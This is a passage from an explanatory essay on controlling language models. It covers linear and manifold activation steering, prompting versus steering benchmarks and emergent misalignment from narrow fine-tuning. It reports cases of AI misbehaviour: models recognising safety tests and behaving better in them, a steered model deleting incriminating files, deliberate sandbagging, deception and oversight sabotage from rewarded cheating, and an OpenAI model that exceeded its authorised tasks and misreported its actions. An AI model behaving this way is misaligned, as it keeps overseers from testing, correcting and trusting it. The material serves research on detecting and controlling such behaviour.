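AI companies also use steering to test their models. A model that detects a safety evaluation may behave better in it than in real use, in which case the developer learns little from the result. Developers can address this by making evaluations more realistic, or by finding directions that represent "this is a test" and steering against them.

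Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with that model, describes an experiment of this kind with 14 vectors. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic steered against one vector at a time at every token position and counted misaligned actions such as deleting evidence of wrongdoing.

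| Evaluation | Mentions of being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios with a temptation to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first evaluation, steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Ten random autoencoder vectors of the same size had a smaller effect on these mentions and produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not just an effect of disturbing the model. Even with the most effective vectors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11%).

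One of Anthropic's vectors clearly affected an input very different from the text used to make it. Anthropic made the vector from two brief descriptions, one of an AI in a simulated conversation with a user and one of an AI in an ordinary conversation. The tempting scenarios contained only automated instructions and no conversation with a user. Yet in one of them, steering against the vector led the model to delete incriminating files, which it had previously refused to do. It is less clear that steering had this effect by removing the model's recognition of a test. Anthropic notes that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning, and it cannot rule out that some of its vectors mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour.

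Anthropic repeated the approach on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 and extended it to deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the main result, which is that steering modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. This might mean that the model would assist with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it would do the same with real requests. According to thezvi, steering made the model talk less about being tested but mostly left its unspoken awareness in place. If so, the vectors captured only part of what the developers wanted to remove.

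Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that it seems largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use internally. The card describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

### Better vectors and bounded strengths

People who steer along single directions acknowledge two weaknesses. First, a steering vector is averaged over the examples used to fit it, so it also captures any other difference between those examples and the ones they are contrasted with, such as the length of the polite sentences. Second, side effects grow with steering strength. Anthropic found that weak steering had negligible effects and strong steering made the model incoherent. Its researchers adjusted the strength by hand and excluded garbled transcripts from the analysis. A strength that worked on single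 prompts was too strong for longer conversations.

The usual response to problems with steering is to improve the vectors and limit their strength. Northeastern University, for example, tells students to write contrasting prompts that differ mainly in the intended concept and to vary their wording and context. Anthropic wants more systematic ways to choose strengths and detect damage. Activation capping limits the intervention further by moving an activation only as far as a set minimum.

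Whether better examples help depends on why the vector was poor. If politeness has one direction and the examples also differed in length, more varied examples will average out the effect of length. If the direction changes with context, they will produce a compromise between the different directions. For example, if requests need a shift of (3, 1) and refusals need (0, 3), an equal mixture gives the vector (1.5, 2). On a request, this makes half the required change to the first number and twice the required change to the second. On a refusal, it adds 1.5 to the first number, which should not change. More examples in the same proportions would only make the estimate of (1.5, 2) more precise.

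Bounding the strength limits the damage that a wrong direction can do, but doesn't correct the direction. The developer would still need a different vector for each context, and a way to choose one when the context is new.

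## The view that control must follow the curved shape of representations

When a steering direction changes with the context, a developer can map how the activations are arranged and steer along the shape they form, instead of averaging the different directions. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in this approach, argues for it in *The Neural Geometry Series*, which its researchers began publishing in May 2026.

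In the opening article, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire expects linear steering with a truthfulness vector to work robustly if truthfulness lies along a straight line in the model. If the underlying shape is more complex, it expects the vector to do nothing or to make the model incoherent. It also thinks curved shapes are common. Besides the rings of days and months, it lists curves for years in history and for characters in a line of text, and smooth surfaces for colours in image models.

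Tools that look for single directions can hide such shapes. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder split this curve into more than twenty features with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", and none of the labels mentioned rhyme.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report the main experiments in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They suggest that the known failures of linear steering (brittleness, incoherence and side effects) come from treating activation space as flat, and are not inherent in altering activations. On this view, developers should look for the right geometry instead of the right direction.

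### Fitting one curve to activations and another to outputs

The simplest experiment uses questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Seven starting days and seven increments make 49 prompts, and each day is the correct answer to seven of them. Wurgaft and colleagues gave these prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and recorded the activation at the last token after layer 28. They then fitted a curve in three steps:

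1. They reduced each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most.
2. They averaged the activations that shared a correct answer, which gave one centroid for each day.
3. They drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, exactly through the seven centroids and closed it into a loop.

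They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of each day and the combined probability of all other tokens. They averaged these distributions over prompts with the same correct answer, took the square root of every probability, and fitted a spline through the results.

Taking the square root of each probability makes distances between distributions easy to measure. The squares of these square roots add up to 1, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two such points, divided by √2, is called the Hellinger distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

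Taking square roots also gives more weight to small probabilities. A rise from 1% to 5% moves a coordinate by 0.12, but a rise from 50% to 54% moves it by 0.03. This matters for weekdays because Llama puts most of the probability on one day and most of the rest on its neighbours, and the small probabilities arrange the outputs in a ring.

### Comparing distances along the two curves

If the activation curve and the output curve reflect the same structure, days that are far apart along one should be far apart along the other. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this for weekdays, months, letters and ages, using questions such as how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with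 correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Even if every letter's centroid were equally far from every other, a curve drawn through them in alphabetical order would put C about three times as far from F as from D, because it passes through D and E on the way. A curve drawn the same way through the outputs would do the same, so distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly. The researchers supplied the order for letters and ages, but for weekdays and months they derived it from the activations, using each centroid's angle in the two directions of greatest variation.

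Steering is a better test, because it shows what the model does at points on the curve.

### Steering from one value to another

On the idealised ring of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre. Its halfway point is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from both Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday, so it doesn't closely resemble any day. The halfway point along the ring is 0.45 from each of Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday. For neighbouring days the two routes hardly differ, since the line from Monday to Tuesday stays at least 0.90 from the centre.

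Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along each route between two centroids. They replaced the model's activation with each point in turn, let the remaining layers run, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Under manifold steering, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, whereas under linear steering it jumped between non-adjacent days. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* has an interactive version in which linear steering leads the model to predict some tokens that are not days of the week.

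To measure how unnatural an output was, the researchers compared the steered distribution *p* with the nearest point *q* on the output curve:

distance = −log(√(*p*₁*q*₁) + √(*p*₂*q*₂) + …)

The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical. If the natural output gives 90% to one day and 10% to another, and the steered output gives 50% to each, the overlap is 0.89 and the distance is 0.11. The paper calls the sum of the distances at all 50 points the "energy".

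| Concept | Energy, manifold steering | Energy, linear steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

Manifold steering had 2.8 times less energy than linear steering on average, but how much this matters depends on the task. Dividing the weekday totals by 50 gives a typical overlap of 0.98 for linear steering and 0.99 for manifold steering, so most outputs were close to natural with either method. For ages, the overlap is 0.76 for linear steering and 0.90 for manifold steering.

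The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Linear steering replaced all 4,096 numbers, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 components used for the fit and left the rest of the prompt's activation in place. Some of the difference in energy could therefore come from how much each method overwrote rather than from the route it took.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by restricting both methods to the same 64 dimensions. They ran the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, with many paraphrases of each question. The curve's advantage almost vanished. Energy was 0.101 for both methods on weekdays, and the curve's energy was slightly lower on letters and slightly higher on months and ages.

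This result is also inconclusive, because neither method steered well. For weekdays, a day was the most likely next token at only 4% to 5% of the points, and the intended day ranked first at the end of the path for 29% of pairs. Oozeer and colleagues point out that a method can get a low energy score just by leaving the output near where it started. Nobody has yet shown how much of the original 2.8-fold advantage is due to the curve itself.

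### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 distributions along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and had an algorithm search for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line between the two centroids, and its targets contained no information about the activation curve. A path that still bent towards that curve would suggest that the model's outputs depend on the same geometry as its activations.

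They scored each path as follows:

*R*² = 1 − (squared distances from the path to the activation curve) / (squared distances from the path to its own average)

A path that lies exactly on the curve scores 1. The optimised paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. The optimised paths bent towards the curve, though for ages they remained some way from it.

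Three restrictions helped the optimised paths match the activation curve. The algorithm could change only 32 of the 64 components. For months, letters and ages, it was also penalised if an activation's overall size differed from that of the endpoints, which discouraged shortcuts through very large activations. Finally, the score did not count departures from the curve in directions where the curve hardly extends. The experiment therefore shows that a restricted search tends to end up near the activation curve, but not that the curve is the only route to those outputs.

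### The flat, density and pullback metrics

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all of these methods as ways of finding the shortest path between two activations. They differ in how they measure length. If π(*t*) is the position at time *t* and π̇(*t*) is the velocity, then

length = ∫ √( π̇(*t*)ᵀ *G*(π(*t*)) π̇(*t*) ) d*t*

The matrix *G*, called a metric, sets the cost of moving in each direction from each point. The paper defines three metrics:

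- The **flat metric** is *G* = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Every step costs its ordinary length, so the shortest path is a straight line. This is linear steering.
- The **density metric** is *G*(*h*) = *I* / (α*e*^(−*E*(*h*)) + β), where *e*^(−*E*(*h*)) is large where activations are common and small where they are rare. Steps through rarely visited regions are expensive, so the shortest path stays among the activations that ordinary inputs produce. This corresponds to manifold steering.
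- The **pullback metric** is *G*(*h*) = *J*(*h*)ᵀ *g* *J*(*h*) + ε*I*. *J*(*h*) contains the rate at which each output changes with each number in the activation, *g* measures distance between outputs, and ε is a small constant. A step costs as much as the change in output that it causes. This corresponds to the reverse test.

For the density metric, suppose that α = 1, β = 0.01, and *e*^(−*E*) is 1 on the ring of weekdays and 0 everywhere else. Under this metric, a step along the ring has about its ordinary length, and a step through the interior has ten times its ordinary length. The ordinary length of the route from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 around the ring and 1.95 in a straight line. Under the metric, the straight route is about 19.5 long, so the route around the ring is much shorter.

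The pullback metric measures a step between activations by how far it moves the model's output. Suppose each activation has two numbers. If raising the first by 1 moves the output by 2, that step has length 2. If changing the second doesn't affect the output, that step has almost no length. Two activations that lead to the same output can therefore be almost no distance apart, however different their numbers are.

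Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the density and pullback metrics give nearly the same paths because activations and outputs reflect one underlying conceptual structure. Their evidence is indirect, since they fitted splines and optimised paths without calculating either metric. Oozeer and colleagues calculated the pullback metric exactly for weekdays, which took about three minutes of processor time for each pair of days. They also trained a small network to approximate the metric, which cut the time to about 30 seconds. The resulting paths differed from the exact ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints.

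The density metric depends on recorded activations. Where there are none, it assigns the same length to a step in every direction, so a developer could use it to detect that a new input's activation is far from the recorded ones, but not to choose which way to move it. The pullback metric depends on the model's later layers, so she could calculate it at the activation of any new input. She could then see how a small change to that activation would affect the output, which tests on other inputs leave uncertain. She would first have to decide which outputs to measure, however, and this is harder for politeness than for the seven days of the week.

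### A simulated car

To test whether the approach works outside language, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The network receives a picture and an action (accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing) and predicts the next picture. Its encoder turns each picture into 64 numbers.

The encoder's activations form a curve that follows the car's position and folds back on itself, so the wall at one end and the goal at the other have similar activations. When the researchers steered along the curve from position −0.4 to 0.4, the predicted pictures showed the car moving smoothly uphill. When they steered in a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. Goodfire says there seem to be large "voids" in activation space that the model can't handle. Sometimes a straight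 line also crosses another part of the curve, and the car appears at the position represented there.

The pictures are good evidence, because the network generates them itself. The numbers are less informative. Distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. In the reverse test, optimised paths were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. But the researchers calculated the "output" from the encoder's activations, not from the predicted pictures. They gave each position a probability based on how close the activation was to the average activation for that position. Both results therefore compare activations with a quantity computed from those same activations, so the close match is largely a result of how the output was defined.

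### Precision on familiar inputs

In the four main language tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues steered prompts from the same templates they had used to fit the curves. The results therefore concern precision, including calibration (a position halfway between two days should produce something halfway between them) and side effects (less probability goes to unrelated tokens). They don't show whether a curve fitted to these questions would work in a legal letter or a conversation. The paper comes closest to unfamiliar material in two experiments where the model learns an invented grid or cylinder of words from its prompt.

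A further experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and made the sums harder by adding up to 20 days. The activations formed a separate ring for each range of increments, and the rings were stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around any of the first three rings still moved the model's answer through the days in order, but the model was less certain on the rings for larger increments. This suggests that a developer might be able to adjust the model's confidence separately from its answer, provided she had first recorded activations at each level of difficulty.

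Manifold steering may be more likely to fail in a new context than an ordinary steering vector. In the example of the polite requests, every activation shifted by (−3, 1) in legal letters, and the vector (3, 1) still pointed from blunt to polite. Manifold steering, as Wurgaft and colleagues applied it, moves the activation to a fixed position instead of adding a vector. A position fitted on office emails would be near (4.5, 2.5), the average for polite emails, whereas polite legal letters average (1.5, 3.5). Moving a legal letter's activation to the email position would make the letter polite, but would also erase whatever the shift represented. A developer could avoid this by adding the difference between two points on the curve to the activation, but she would be assuming that the curve keeps its shape and orientation in the new context.

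Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple. Each concept has a known set of values, and the model answers with one of them. They have not tested refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and they say that such concepts might involve several geometric structures or "an altogether different object". They measured only the next token, whereas a trait like sycophancy appears over a whole reply. They steered only final answers, and suggest that the most interesting uses would alter intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

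The two approaches to steering have therefore mostly succeeded on different problems. Researchers have used single directions to change refusals and character in free conversation, with noticeable side effects. The evidence for steering along curves comes from concepts with a known order and one-word answers. Nobody has shown that the traits on which linear steering fails have curved representations, so the claim that ignoring curvature causes the general failures of linear steering goes well beyond the evidence.

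### Whether there is a manifold to follow

One objection is that the word "manifold" implies more than the method establishes. Deep Manifold's *Single Token Geometry 04*, a blog post promoting a rival theory of neural networks, argues that the fitted curves are only traces of the model's computation. When its author asked Goodfire for a definition, the company replied that manifolds are "surfaces that locally resemble Euclidean space". According to the post, this does not explain what produces the shape, what limits movement along it, or why an intervention along it should remain meaningful. The post recommends manifold steering for diagnosis and limited control, but favours shaping a model's geometry through better data and training.

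The post does not test its own theory, but the objection has some merit. A spline can pass through any set of distinct centroids in any order, so fitting one is not evidence that the model uses a curve. A smooth loop would connect the weekdays even if they were seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues believe. Manifold steering from Monday to Thursday would also still produce natural outputs at Tuesday and Wednesday, because at those points it gives the model an average of real activations. Any evidence for a continuous curve therefore has to come from the points between centroids.

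Oozeer and colleagues make the more modest claim that a researcher can learn a useful approximation of a smooth manifold. They explicitly do not assert that a true one exists, since their data consist of clusters of paraphrases around a limited number of facts. An approximation may be enough for a developer to move between recorded values. But if the curve is only the researcher's way of joining known points, there is little reason to expect it to predict where a novel input will lie.

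### Steering towards behaviour that nobody has recorded

A second objection is that the method needs a recording of every value it steers between. To place the centroid for Wednesday, a researcher needs prompts to which the model answers "Wednesday". She also has to know the order of the values and whether they form a loop. She cannot make these recordings for a behaviour the model has never shown.

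Oozeer and colleagues remove part of this requirement. They train their small network on distances between outputs, so it needs neither labels for individual prompts nor an order for the values. It reached its targets more reliably than the spline. The intended day was the most likely output at the end of 76% of its weekday paths, compared with 29% of the spline's. But the comparison favoured the new method, because it replaced the whole activation while the spline replaced only 64 components. Its paths were also less natural than the spline's on letters and ages, the two larger sets of values. And the network still learns from activations that the model has already produced.

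In *Activation Flow* (September 2026), Tan, Le and Williams-King go further and construct activations that they have not recorded. They address sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. An evaluator who wants to make the model answer honestly has no honest activations from which to calculate a steering vector, but she may know the correct answers to some of the questions.

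Activation Flow starts with *k* multiple-choice questions and the scores that the sandbagging model gives to the four answers. It keeps the scores of the wrong answers and sets a target for the correct one that is 5 above the highest of them. After the softmax, the correct answer would have at least 98% of the probability among the four. The method then looks for a single vector *x* that moves the scores on all *k* questions towards their targets when added to each activation. At every step it solves

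*J*(*x*) · (change in *x*) = (wanted change in scores)

Here *J* is the matrix of rates at which the scores change with *x*, the same kind of matrix as in the pullback metric. With 40 questions there are 160 scores, while an activation in one of the models has 3,584 numbers, so infinitely many changes in *x* satisfy the equation. One version of the method always takes the smallest such change and reaches the targets almost exactly. Another moves only along the five directions that change the scores most, and generally misses the targets.

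The researchers made each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) sandbag in two ways. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly, and they separately trained it further to answer incorrectly unless it received a password. The six sandbagging models averaged 5% correct on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions. The table gives averages after the researchers had used 40 labelled ARC-Easy questions.

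| Method | New ARC-Easy questions | OpenBookQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Flow, smallest change | 61% | 50% |
| Activation Flow, five directions | 85% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on the same 40 questions | 88% | 73% |
| Honest models, for comparison | 92% | 79% |

Matching the targets exactly led to worse results on new questions. The smallest-change version answered 92% of the labelled questions correctly but only 61% of the new ones, while the five-direction version scored 84% and 85%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the directions that affect the scores only weakly are specific to the labelled questions. With only one labelled question, the five-direction version mostly learned which letter to choose. On one of the locked models, it gave that letter for 65 of 100 new questions.

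The researchers never used OpenBookQA, a separate dataset, for fitting, so the improvement on it is some evidence that the control works on unfamiliar inputs. However, those inputs were still multiple-choice science questions, and the models already had the hidden ability. Activation Flow also requires someone who knows what the output should be. It therefore answers the objection for unrecorded behaviour that a developer can specify by example, but not for behaviour that she cannot specify.

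The resulting vectors also complicate the claim that activations and outputs share one geometry. The researchers had access to honest activations in these experiments, so they could calculate an ordinary steering vector for comparison. Activation Flow's direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a typical cosine of 0.05, compared with 1 for identical directions and 0.01 for random ones. Yet the two directions worked about equally well at the same layer on three of the six models. On two models trained to require a password, one of them outside the main six, Activation Flow reached 72% and 82%, while the ordinary vector never exceeded 3%. Very different changes to the activations can therefore produce similar behaviour, and knowing the desired output is not enough to recover the activations that would normally produce it.

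## The view that control comes from prompts and training, checked by behaviour

A developer who cares about a model's answers may see little reason to study its activations if very different activations can lead to the same answers. On the third view of control, she writes instructions or trains the model on examples, tests its behaviour, and repeats this until the results are good enough. She can treat the model as opaque, as GenCtrl does when it measures control using only inputs and outputs.

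On this view, prompts suit novel inputs because their effect can vary with the input. A steering vector adds the same numbers to the model's activations for a request, a legal letter and a refusal, whereas an instruction to be polite lets the model express politeness differently in each. In the earlier example, where polite requests needed a shift of (3, 1) and polite refusals needed (0, 3), one prompt could in principle produce both shifts. Training can also cover more kinds of input, so that fewer of the users' inputs are novel. But the developer has to trust that the model will generalise from her instructions and examples as she intended.

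### Prompts and steering on the same task

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares prompting, fine-tuning and edits to activations on the same task. The task is to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies to ordinary instructions. The benchmark covers two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer.

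For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and the unsteered Gemma model wrote 72 that did not. The researchers trained the steering and fine-tuning methods on these examples. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, and placed that instruction before each request.

A language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), following the original instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

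score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

A fluent reply that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept scores 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. A zero for fluency, following the instruction or including the concept makes the overall score zero, so a method gains nothing by producing gibberish that contains the concept. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and tested it on five others.

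| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and add the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | Adds an ordinary steering vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
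| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of one labelled feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The scores are averages over the two layers. Because of the cost, full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts.

Prompting scored highest overall, although even on the larger model it got little more than half of the available points. The ordinary steering vector scored much lower. For every steering method in the benchmark, raising the strength made replies follow the instruction less well.

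However, the methods in the table that change weights didn't always beat those that edit activations. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it trains an edit to activations, and it beat LoRA, which changes weights. The methods that did well had mostly learned from the replies they were supposed to produce, whereas a difference of means only records how two groups of activations differ. Difference of means was very good at detecting concepts, slightly better than a language model asked to do the same. When the researchers chose autoencoder features by how well the features detected a concept, steering with them worked no better than steering with features whose labels matched the concept.

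Those labels may have held the autoencoders back. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags people had given Stack Exchange posts and kept the best matches. Steering with these features scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench but below prompting. They call prompting a hard baseline to match because models are trained to respond to prompts, and they describe steering with features as a form of controlled damage.

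AxBench is also a narrow test. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's concepts come from autoencoder features and are often very specific. Getting a model to mention a bridge differs from keeping it honest through a long conversation. The test instructions were everyday requests, so the scores give little evidence about control on novel inputs.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

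In 2026 the steering method in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) overtook prompting on part of AxBench. Prompts, like steering vectors, change a model's activations. To measure a prompt's steering effect, Heyman and Vandeputte run the model on the same reply with and without the steering instruction and subtract one set of activations from the other. They found that the effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas a steering vector usually has the same strength at every token.

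Their method learns to reproduce this pattern. At each layer, it changes the activation *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* + α · max(0, *h*·*w* + *b*) · *z*

Here *z* is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and *w* and *b* determine how strongly each token is steered. If *h*·*w* + *b* is −1, the token's activation does not change, and if *h*·*w* + *b* is 3, the activation moves by 3α*z*. Training adjusts *z*, *w* and *b* until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones.

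At layer 20, the best version scored 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.12 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. The prompting score seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) obtained almost the same figure for the larger model with its own implementation. On the smaller model, the gain came with noticeably less relevant replies.

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three character traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up), which matter more for safety than the concepts in AxBench. They compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved.

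| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Trained to imitate prompts, equal strength at every token | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate prompts, strength set for each token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The scores measure how strongly replies show the trait, so higher scores mean more successful steering. The two imitation methods scored about equally well here, which suggests that most of the improvement came from imitating prompts at every layer rather than from varying the steering strength.

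Heyman and Vandeputte got mixed results when they compared prompting with steering on instructions about format and language. Prompting did better on Gemma-2-9B, at 86% against 72% for the best steering method, but steering did better on two of the other three models. Adding steering to a prompt usually worked better than the prompt alone.

The claim that prompts always outperform edits to activations is therefore out of date. But the successful edits still had to be trained to imitate prompts, and where possible the researchers kept only examples on which the prompt had worked. If a prompt fails on an unfamiliar kind of input, there is no obvious reason why an edit trained to imitate it would succeed.

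### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on inputs very different from the fine-tuning examples, in ways the developer didn't intend. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

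Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it also occurs in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not produce the effect.

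Removing the original model's safety training made little difference to these results. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when the grader rewarded inaccurate answers. A score contains far less information than a set of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

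The fine-tuned models misbehave only some of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, on 168 prompts from outside those domains, with eight replies to each. The medical and sports models each gave misaligned replies 27% of the time, and the financial model did so 35% of the time. A developer who asked one of these models a single question would therefore probably see nothing wrong.

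The effect also does not appear under all conditions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data and argues that it may partly reflect artefacts of datasets and evaluations. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding cheating on real coding tasks during training increased deception and sabotage of oversight without producing broad misalignment. They also found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, as measured on their questions.

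### Evil characters and similar prompts

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues compared autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment, including one they call the "toxic persona". Adding the toxic persona's direction to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

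In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the spread depends on how similar a new prompt is to the training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured the distance between each prompt's activation in the original model and the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had a language model rate how evil its answers were. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil rating was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

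The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best, though many layers showed the same pattern. In all their datasets except the insecure code data, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which might explain part of the result for those three datasets. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

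The two explanations may be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen an evil character mostly for prompts like those in the training data. But fine-tuning differs from instructing a model to play an evil character. When Li and colleagues used a prompt to tell models to be evil, distance from the fine-tuning data made no difference.

Both lines of work raise difficulties for the view that a model's internals can remain opaque. A developer who tested only the quality of the code would have missed the malicious answers. The toxic persona feature sometimes revealed that a training procedure was producing misalignment before the behavioural test did.

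### When good conduct spreads

If training on bad code can worsen a model's behaviour in general, training on good conduct might improve it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a language model write realistic conversations in 12 domains, designed to call for 15 traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They trained one model on a mix of 5% these conversations and 95% the usual reinforcement learning data, and another on the usual data alone, using the same computing power for each.

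The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The gains were statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the declines were significant on three.

A stricter version confined the special 5% to conversations about health. This model still beat its comparison on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score on a test of general misalignment rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, which could be due to chance.

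This is good evidence that trained conduct can carry over to other subjects and kinds of task, but weaker evidence that the model acquired one general trait of good conduct. If it had, scores on different alignment tests should rise and fall together, but across OpenAI's models the average correlation between tests was only 0.11. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the model trained on all 12 domains lost less of its alignment when they later fine-tuned it on bad medical answers, though they say further work is needed to isolate the cause.

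### A model that exceeded its authority

Developers who rely on prompts and training still need to test how the model behaves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

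OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to complete long tasks with little human involvement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company faced a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. These goals can conflict during a difficult task, and a developer can't write an instruction for every such conflict in advance.

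OpenAI's behavioural tests found the problem before the planned release, but they cannot show how often the model would have exceeded its authority in situations the tests did not include. Checking is also harder when the model reports its actions inaccurately, because testers have to examine the actions themselves.

### Removing a concept during training

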